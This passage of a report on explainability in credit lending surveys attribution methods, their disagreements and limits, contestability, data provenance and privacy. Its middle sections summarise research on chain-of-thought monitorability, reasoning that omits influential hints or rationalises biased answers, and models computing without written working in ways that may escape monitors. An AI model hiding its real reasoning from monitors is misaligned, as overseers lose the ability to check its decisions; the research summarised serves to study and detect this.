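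A more basic weakness is that the test compares the attributions with the process that generated the data, although a faithful explanation should match the network. Katakam's networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, including the random errors in it, so they may well have learned to use some of the noise features. If so, an attribution that correctly identified those features would get a lower score.

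A common test on real data is remove and retrain, or ROAR. Researchers rank the features by their average attribution, replace the top ones with their mean values, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. A good ranking should make accuracy fall fast. Katakam applied this test to 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted, and found almost no difference between five attribution methods. The areas under their accuracy curves, where lower is better, ranged from 0.374 to 0.383. This suggests that all five can find the features that matter across the whole portfolio. It does not show that any of them correctly explains a particular refusal, and the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

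*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanation tools without known answers by comparing the explanations of many models that perform about equally well. If two models respond differently to a feature, their explanations should differ accordingly. LIME and SHAP usually identified the top features, but neither was entirely right about whether a feature raises or lowers the output, which an applicant needs to know at least as much as the ranking.

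Even a faithful attribution is easy to misread. Suppose local rents have no relationship to default on their own, but help the model estimate how much of an applicant's income is left to spend. The model uses rents, so a large attribution for them is accurate, but a loan officer might wrongly conclude that people in expensive areas are more likely to default. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all give weight to them.

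In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) tested whether attributions help the people who use them. The attributions were heat maps showing which parts of a picture most affected an image classifier's output. They were good enough for spotting biases in simple cases but of little use for understanding a model in complex ones.

### How often the methods disagree

Running several methods and trusting what they have in common may not get a lender around these problems, because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according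 to another.

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement in several ways. Suppose LIME's top three features are debt ratio, income and missed payments, in that order, while SHAP's are income, debt ratio and age. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0. Other measures test whether the two methods agree on the direction in which each feature pushes the output.

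The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 features, than about criminal defendants, described by seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for a simple statistical model. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on 95% of the top regions.

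A survey showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how to choose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Newer measurements on credit data show a similar pattern. Pratama and Tseng trained an ensemble of five models on 32,581 loan applications and compared the overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME. The two tools shared eight of their top ten features, but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owned their home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The rank correlation on the eight shared features was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only eight features, that correlation could easily be chance. A lender that must name its main reasons for refusing a loan could therefore give quite different reasons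 depending on the tool it used.

*XALIGN* (2026) applied LIME and two versions of SHAP to the German loan data. All three agreed on the effects of the loan's size and duration, and that being in the youngest age groups raised the output. For several older groups, LIME and one version of SHAP found that age lowered the output, while the other version found almost no effect. The paper recommends presenting the effect as uncertain where the methods disagree instead of forcing a single explanation, which seems sensible for a lender too.

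Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that explanations are correct than it looks, however. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different methods give more similar explanations. Two methods may also agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

Some variation in explanations comes from the model and not from the explanation method. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores with a simple linear formula and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. The SHAP values differed somewhat between models. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments, but SHAP reversed that order for two of the five models. Those models may have learned slightly different rules, in which case SHAP described each one correctly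 and a lender's stated reasons would depend on which model it had trained.

With this much room for choice, whoever controls both the model and the explanation method can choose an explanation that flatters the decision.

### Why an attribution does not show what a change would do

An applicant who learns that income raised their predicted risk by 0.225 will probably conclude that earning more would lower it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

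- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the baseline group.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the actual case.

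A model that uses only income illustrates the cause of this problem. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal f(x) − average f, the applicant's predicted risk minus the average. If the predicted risk is 0.30 at £700 a week and the average is 0.20, the attribution is 0.10, whether the predicted risk rises or falls between £700 and £750. The attribution therefore contains no information about how the predicted risk would change if the applicant's income changed.

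The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose an auditor wants to use attributions to decide whether a model's predicted risk rises with income near a given applicant. Sensitivity is the auditor's chance of recognising a model in which it does, in the worst case, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a model in which it doesn't. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule based only on the attributions,

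specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no such rule has a better guarantee than the coin. The proof takes any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant and adjusts the models far away from the applicant until both get the same attribution. This requires models flexible enough to bend in one place without changing in another, which neural networks of a reasonable size are.

This is a worst-case result, and the models in the proof might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks for each dataset and picked 20 cases. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better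 on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

People do rely on the inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival results, but a criterion with a value near zero can still have a large effect.

Simpler models can avoid the problem. If the lender constrains its model so that predicted risk never rises with income, the applicant can be sure that a raise won't hurt their application, though this guarantee comes from the constraint, not the attribution. For an unconstrained model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying it directly. The lender can rerun the application with incomes of £750, £800 and £850 and report the results, which takes almost no computation for a model of this kind.

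### Whether an explanation can show that the refusal was wrong

Some rejected loan applicants think the lender made a mistake, and they want to prove it rather than get advice on how to pass next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines whether popular explanation methods can help them do so. The paper judges a lender by the lender's own standards. A decision is correct if it matches the one the lender's cut-off would give if the lender knew the real probability that someone with the applicant's features will repay.

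An applicant would normally look for a mistake by comparing an explanation with common sense, but an explanation that defies common sense doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the chance of approval, which seems absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model must then be wrong about someone similar to this applicant. But the refusal may still be right. For example, if the lender declines anyone with a default risk above 0.40, and the model estimates the applicant's risk at 0.60 when it is really 0.55, the refusal is correct under the lender's rule.

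Counterfactuals have the same limitation. If a nearly identical person would have got the loan, at least one decision may be wrong, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. Sometimes both decisions are right, for instance when one person is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to borrow. The paper reaches the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a rule, such as "debt ratio above 35% and at least one missed payment", that leads to the same decision in nearly all similar cases where it applies.

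Most models make some mistakes, so evidence of a mistake in a nearby case gives a lender little reason to reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the lender a better reason.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is an incorrect input. A loan applicant has a strong case if they can show that the lender counted a debt they had already repaid and that the model approves the corrected application. Showing this requires a copy of the data and a way to rerun the model, but no explanation method.

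Another reason for a lender to change a decision is information outside the model's features, such as the applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender should then change the decision even if the model made the best possible prediction from the information it had.

The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times with different random settings, and 70 of the resulting models decline the applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. A lender would find it hard to defend a decision that depended so heavily on a random setting, even though the disagreement doesn't establish that the refusal was a mistake.

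### Turning attributions into sentences

Few applicants can understand a list of attributions, so some researchers propose having a language model turn the list into prose. Pratama and Tseng built such a system for their credit model. They gave a language model with 2.7 billion parameters the applicant's details and the four strongest factors, and told it to write two or three sentences using at least three named features.

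In one case examined in detail, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the written explanation didn't mention it. It listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it.

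A single case cannot show how often this happens, and larger models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the text was fluent and would have passed a casual review. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that every feature in the text was among the factors supplied, that the text gives the correct direction for each feature's effect, and that it includes the largest factor. This text would have failed all three checks. A text that passes them can still misdescribe the model if the attributions it is based on are unfaithful.

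### Why a language model's stated reasoning can be evidence

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, it can also produce stated reasoning, often called chain of thought. It generates this text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes "the debt ratio is too high" before it writes "decline", the earlier words can influence the later one, whereas a SHAP chart that the lender produces the next day cannot have influenced the recommendation.

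*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's chain of thought as an unusual opportunity for AI safety, because people can read it for signs that the system intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and that developers' later choices could make the chain of thought less informative.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a mistake carries through to the answer, the model was using the text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it another way. The results depended on the model and the task, so nobody can assign a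 model a single level of faithfulness.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the content of a model's reasoning affected its answers, but that its later explanations did not mention this effect. A lender should therefore keep the original reasoning rather than rely on an explanation generated after an applicant complains.

### Testing whether the reasoning leaves something out

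Stated reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model the same question with and without an added hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. A lender could run the same test by adding "the branch manager expects this one to be declined" to an application.

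Models trained to reason at length before answering do better on this test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these models mention such hints significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. They still leave many out, as Anthropic researchers reported the same year in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

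How often a model mentions a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A lender that tested its system with only one kind of hint could greatly overestimate or underestimate the system's honesty.

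These tests use artificial hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with naturally worded questions. Some models gave consistently biased answers and justified them with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the bias. Others took clearly illogical shortcuts on hard problems. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but still had some of these problems.

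### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

Recent work often measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Incomplete reasoning can still be monitorable if it contains what a reader needs to answer a particular question. For example, an auditor checking whether a model considered an applicant's nationality does not need a full account of the model's computation.

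In 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a broad set of tests in which a monitor, usually another language model, reads a model's reasoning and tries to answer a question about that model's behaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes these tests.

- **Intervention tests** change the input and check whether the monitor can identify the change that affected the answer, as in the hint experiments.
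- **Process tests** use problems with a known, limited set of solution methods and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks whose output has a known property and check whether the monitor can find signs of it in the reasoning.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. The DiffusionGemma study applied the tests to DiffusionGemma, a language model with an unusual design, and to its conventional counterpart, Gemma. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, but the two models were about equally easy to monitor.

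Intervention tests need careful scoring, because a model might have given the same answer without the intervention. Suppose a lender submits 100 applications to a language model and it declines 60. When the lender adds the branch manager's remark, it declines 80. At least 20 of those 80 refusals are due to the remark, which is a share of 0.25. It would be unreasonable to expect the monitor to blame the remark for all 80. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the score

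monitorability = min (share of these outcomes that the monitor flags / smallest share the intervention must have caused, 1)

If the monitor attributes 10 of the 80 refusals to the remark, the flagged share is 10 / 80 = 0.125, and the score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5.

The score is better than a simple detection rate but still imperfect, because a monitor that flagged 20 of the 80 refusals would get the maximum score even if the remark had caused a different 20. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a related problem with an earlier measure, whose score can rise without monitors getting better at detecting the answers an intervention caused.

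A model's stated reasoning can only reveal what the model writes down, so it matters how much the model can do without writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports AISI's measurements of recent models, including a test on maths problems that the models had to answer without written working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was at most 6 minutes.

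Assessing a loan application is a different task from competition maths, but it probably takes far less than 40 minutes of thought. A model this capable could plausibly settle on a recommendation before it writes anything, and its written reasoning might then mention only some of what influenced it. If the reasoning does not mention an applicant's nationality, this is only weak evidence that nationality played no part. The lender can get stronger evidence by submitting the same applications many times with only the nationality changed and comparing how often the model declines them.

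## How data affect what can be explained

SHAP and similar methods describe a decision in terms of the model's features. Even a faithful attribution is of little use to a loan applicant who does not know what a feature measures, and the ranking it gives can be arbitrary when two features carry nearly the same information. Other questions are about the training data, such as past loans or text. The lender can answer those only if someone kept the data and is allowed to disclose them.

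### Whether the features mean anything

An applicant can check a feature such as "months since last missed payment" against their own bank statements and dispute it if it is wrong. They also know how to improve it, because it rises by one for each month they pay on time. But even this plain feature can hide a choice by the developer, who has to enter some value for people who have never missed a payment. If the developer enters 0, the model treats them as if they had missed a payment this month. If the developer enters a placeholder such as 999, the explanation will wrongly show a missed payment 83 years ago.

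Developers often build new features out of old ones. Principal component analysis, or PCA, replaces correlated features with uncorrelated mixtures of them. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of −0.8, because people who earn more tend to have lower ratios. If the developer first puts both on the same scale, PCA produces

c₁ = (income − debt ratio) / √2

c₂ = (income + debt ratio) / √2

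A loan officer might call c₁ financial headroom, since it is high for people with good incomes and modest debts. c₂ has no everyday name. It is high for people who earn a lot and still owe a lot relative to their income. If SHAP shows that c₂ lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, that may be right, but the applicant cannot change c₂ alone, because paying off debt lowers c₂ and also raises c₁. The developer can translate these two mixtures back by hand. This is harder with 200 original features, because each mixture may contain a little of all of them.

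Features that a model learns are even harder to explain. A neural network might condense two years of bank transactions into 64 numbers, and nobody chose what any of them measures. A points table with a row for "learned feature 17, over 1.3: 40 points" has the same simple form as the lender's table, but the applicant can only use it to check the addition. This is why Rudin assumed a table of meaningful features when arguing for simple models.

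*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction from David Heald, who studies transparency in government. Transparency is nominal if the people who receive the information cannot understand or use it, and effective if they can. If a lender published the definitions of all 64 learned features, the transparency would be nominal for most applicants.

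### Why correlated features have no reliable order

Income and the debt ratio both mean something to an applicant, who may reasonably ask which of them matters more. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this question can lack a satisfactory answer. They consider rankings of features by importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values, and define three properties that people want from a ranking:

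- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the lender retrains the model with different random choices.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is not the completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.)

The theorem assumes only that the lender's training procedure could produce at least one model that gives income the larger attribution and at least one that gives the debt ratio the larger attribution. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It matters in practice when the two models are about equally accurate, because the lender then has no reason to prefer either.

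No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say income. If it is also stable, it puts income first even for the model that relies more on the debt ratio. But a faithful ranking would put the debt ratio first for that model, so this ranking is not faithful.

Gradient boosting shows how the conflicting models arise. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of the error that the debt ratio could also have explained, so later trees are less likely to use the debt ratio. The software often trains each tree on a random sample of the loans, so chance can decide which feature is used first. When Caraker and colleagues turned the sampling off, 50 models trained on the same data ranked the features identically. The rankings differed again when they trained the models on different subsets of the data, as a lender does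 whenever it adds new loans.

They also estimate the size of the head start. If T splits are shared between two equally useful features with correlation ρ, the feature that goes first gets T / (2 − ρ²) of them and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²). Assuming that attributions are proportional to splits, the ratio between the two attributions is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 1 / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. Out of 100 splits, the favoured feature would get about 74 and the other 26. One model would make income look almost three times as important as the debt ratio, and the next might do the reverse. A negative correlation of the same size gives the same result because the formula squares the correlation.

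Measured ratios are mostly much smaller at high correlations. Caraker and colleagues trained boosted trees on artificial data and counted the splits:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees three levels deep | Trees six levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

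A corrected formula for one-split trees, 1 / (1 − 0.6ρ²), gives a ratio of about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.8. The ranking is still unreliable with a smaller ratio, because even a slight lead puts one feature first.

### What the theorem establishes about income and debt

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. The formula for gradient boosting also requires assumptions about how trees divide their splits and that attributions are proportional to splits. The check shows that the formula follows from these assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. In 50 models of a breast cancer dataset, the attribution per split varied between features by about 35% for one-split trees and 66% for deeper ones. Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude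 prediction.

The theorem applies to a pair of features only if the Rashomon property holds for them. Caraker and colleagues derive this property for interchangeable features, meaning that a model could swap their roles without losing accuracy. Income and the debt ratio are correlated, but one of them may well predict default better in a lender's data. If so, every good model might put that one first, and a faithful, stable and complete order for the pair would exist.

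Experiments in the same paper show that the problem can fade quickly as the features' true effects diverge. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal true effects, retrained models disagreed about the order of two features 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the features' coefficients differed by 0.2, the rate fell to 19%, and at a difference of 0.5 it was zero. Two of the paper's tables conflict for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, with one giving a rate of 48% and the other zero.

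The paper's introduction describes a credit model in which SHAP ranks income first in roughly half of 20 retrained versions and the debt ratio first in the other half. In the paper's own simulation of credit data, however, income and the debt ratio changed places only 8% of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. In a dataset of 32,581 real loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.5 or more, including age and length of credit history at 0.86, and none of the pairs was unstable. A high correlation is therefore a reason for the lender to test its rankings, but not evidence that they are wrong.

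Explanations can also disagree when features are uncorrelated. In Li's simulated credit scores, SHAP reversed the order of two almost equally important features for some models, even though all the features were independent. The models were of different types, so they could differ more than models that were retrained with only a new random seed.

To see how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. 68% of the datasets had at least one pair of correlated features whose order more than 10% of the models reversed. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair was enough to count, so the survey does not show that most rankings are unreliable. A lender whose model uses a dozen features might have no unstable pair.

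For a declined applicant, the order of the reasons in their own case matters more than average importance. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were turned down, the main reason changed depending on which of 25 retrained models the lender used. Some of these changes would hardly matter to the applicant, since "salary too low" and "bonus too low" call for similar action, but a change from income to debt would matter more.

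### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models with different random seeds, calculate SHAP values for each and average them. The lender can keep using its original model to make decisions, because the other models are used only for the explanation. In one set of simulations, averaging cut the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%.

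Twenty-five models are not always enough. To keep the error rate for a pair at 5%, the lender needs about

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

models, where Δ is the average gap between the two features' attributions and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. Twenty-five models suffice if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For two features in the breast cancer data, the perimeter and the area of cell nuclei, the gap was only 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires about 120 models. Averaging 25 models reduced the reversals for that pair from 45% to 30%. The paper reports none with 50 models, but it had only trained 50, so there was probably no second set to disagree with.

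Averaging also adds noise if the models have learned different interactions between features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that averaging helped little when features were uncorrelated and helped more as correlation rose.

Making explanations more stable can leave factors tied. When the averaged gap between income and the debt ratio is too small to distinguish from chance, the lender reports that they were jointly the main factors. This is more honest than ranking them arbitrarily, but an applicant with £200 a month to spare still doesn't know whether to spend it on debt repayments or on a course that might lead to a better-paid job.

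Averaging also has a drawback that seems more serious for someone disputing a refusal. The average describes what the lender's training procedure tends to produce, but a single model turned the applicant down. If that model relied mainly on income, an average that reports a tie is unfaithful to it. Caraker and colleagues accept this and distinguish between explaining one model and explaining a class of models. An auditor who wants conclusions that still hold after next year's retraining has good reason to prefer the average, but an applicant who wants to know what happened needs the attribution for the model that made the decision, perhaps with a warning that a retrained model could rank the features differently.

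The lender could avoid the problem by dropping one of the two features, at the risk of losing accuracy. It could also use PCA to remove the correlation, but then the applicant would receive an explanation in terms of c₁ and c₂.

### What a record of the data can answer

Someone has to record where the data came from, known as its provenance, because neither the model nor an attribution shows it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. In the datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what the dataset is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

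The most important entry for the lender's past loans might describe who is missing from them. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its data contain few outcomes for applicants it considered risky. If the model gives a low score for a debt ratio of 42%, the evidence may come from a few unusual customers whom a loan officer approved anyway. No explanation method would reveal this, because the model processes a ratio of 42% in the same way however many borrowers with that ratio were in the data.

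A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. An auditor can learn from it that a third of the debt figures came from a credit bureau, but not whether a particular applicant's figure did. An applicant who has repaid a debt that still appears on file needs a record of that figure's source, date and any later changes. The lender therefore needs to keep both kinds of record.

Which parts of the data's history are lost depends on where the data came from. A developer who scrapes text from the web can save each page's address and the date, but often cannot find out who wrote the text or whether the author copied it. The page may later change or disappear. If a lender buys data in which the seller has filled gaps in the income column with estimates, the lender can't tell which incomes are estimates unless the seller marked them.

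A model trained on synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, can learn patterns that don't exist in real ones. Suppose a developer adds 5,000 artificial borrowers because the lender has few real ones under 25, and the model then learns that young people with two credit cards default often. That pattern may have come from the generator's assumptions rather than from any actual borrower, so anyone tracing it would need the generator's settings and the data its developer used.

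### Estimating which training examples mattered

A more ambitious kind of provenance connects an output to the examples that shaped it. The lender could in principle remove one past loan, retrain the model and see how the applicant's score changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 past loans would mean retraining the model 10,000 times.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They work for models such as neural networks, whose weights developers adjust in small steps to reduce error:

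influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output to explain and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the error on z would change with a small change in each weight. If the weight changes that help the model fit z also help it produce q, the gradients for z and q point in similar directions and the influence is high. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, and its inverse emphasizes weight changes that would barely raise that error.

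The formula assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, which rarely happens with neural networks. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both Warsaw and Poland. If only the model trained on the full text learned the construction or the fact, the removed sentences were presumably the reason, and a good method should rank them among the most influential.

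The results depended on what the model had learned. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For facts, the figure was at most 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia. In a closer look at the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only half of it, such as Paris but not France.

Removing the supporting sentences for 3,221 facts from the training data lowered the share of those facts that the model got right only from 20.5% to 17.3%, which suggests that it also learns facts from indirect evidence. An influence method that points to such evidence may be correct, but it will be hard to use for someone who wants to know where a claim came from.

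In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents contained each one. When one document taught a fact, an influence method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught the same fact in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced its success rate to almost zero.

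One cause is that the usual measure of error gives little weight to the words that matter most. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. For a word that the model has learned with 99% confidence, this factor is 0.01, and the signal disappears when the method averages over a whole document. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of source documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Ordinary keyword search also did well, but the invented facts contained distinctive names that made the search easy.

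Even a good influence score only estimates how a model would behave without a given training example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting examples. If an auditor suspects that one batch of old loans has biased a credit model, retraining without that batch gives better evidence than an influence score and takes little compute for such a small model.

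### Searching the training text

Text matching is simpler because it looks for passages in the training data that contain the same words as the output. The best-known system is OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo language models. It searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

OLMoTrace is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. A program can therefore look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those that are longest and made of the rarest words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and puts the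 most relevant ones first.

Suppose the lender's language model writes that "seasonal workers are a poor credit risk", and the wording matches an old forum post in its training data. The match would give the loan officer a reason to distrust the remark, but it would not show that the post caused the remark. The model could have learned the same idea from many documents that put it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes or as evidence that a statement is true.

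Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), which counts copies with the same kind of index, notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to hide a copy. Its counts are therefore minimums, and they exclude a late stage of training that is not in the index. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective on code passages longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables.

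*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) describes a newer system that also looks for related wording. A language model suggests synonyms and associated terms, and the system looks these up in a suffix array and filters the results by meaning. On a standard test, the wider set of terms matched 85% of the relevant documents, compared with 70% for the original terms. The search is much slower. Its first stage took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a conventional index of the same documents.

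Both approaches need the training data themselves. An influence method must calculate a gradient for every example it considers, which also requires the model's weights, and text matching searches the text itself. The summary of sources that EU law requires some providers to publish is not enough for either. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, note that this rules out most models whose weights are public, because their developers have not released the data. Even when the data are available, the storage and computing requirements are an obstacle. Their index for one model took up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

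A developer can instead prepare for tracing during training. *DebugLM* (2026) describes a language model that learns to tag each answer with the name of the dataset it drew on. A user would then not need to search the data. But the tag is itself an output of the model and can be wrong, and it identifies a dataset, not a document. The method also cannot help with models that were already trained without it.

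### When the explanation contains someone else's data

Some of the most useful explanations consist of other people's records. Arya and colleagues proposed showing a loan officer past customers who resemble the applicant. The officer may already have access to those customers' files, but the applicant does not and should not. Influence methods, which identify the training records that most affected a decision, raise the same privacy problem if they trace a refusal to a particular borrower who defaulted in 2023.

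Removing names offers limited protection. If the lender tells an applicant in a small town that the most similar past customer was a 41-year-old vet who borrowed £30,000 and stopped paying, neighbours may know who that was. Reporting instead that 11 of 40 similar borrowers missed payments is safer, but the applicant can no longer check whether the 40 were really similar. Counterfactual explanations can avoid this conflict between privacy and explanation if the software invents the alternative applicant, but they reveal a real person's finances if it picks the nearest applicant whom the lender approved.

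Language models can disclose personal data without anyone asking for an explanation. Barmina and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reproduced sensitive personal identifiers from their training text. In their own tests on three models, 0.14% to 0.52% of outputs contained long word-for-word copies of training text when the prompts came from the beginnings of training documents, compared with at most 0.03% when the prompts were ordinary sentences. These figures cover all training text, most of which is not personal. Tracing tools such as OLMoTrace can help find such leaks, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can also make personal information in the training data easier to find.

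Developers can limit leaks during training with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise. In its basic form, it guarantees for any possible result that

P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by no more than about 10.5%. This conflicts directly with tracing. An influence method looks for individual records that made a difference, and differential privacy ensures that no single record makes much of one. The lender could still explain the refusal in terms of the applicant's own income and debts, but it could not honestly attribute it to a handful of past borrowers.

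Privacy can also prevent an explanation by keeping data from being recorded. To check whether the model scores women lower than men with the same finances, an auditor needs to know which applicants are women. If the lender never asked, the auditor has to guess from first names or commission a separate survey, and errors in the guesses can hide a real difference. As a compromise, the lender can store such data separately and let only the auditor use them. The auditor can then publish average scores for each group without showing any applicant's entry to the loan officer or feeding it to the model.

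## Suppliers, access and missing information

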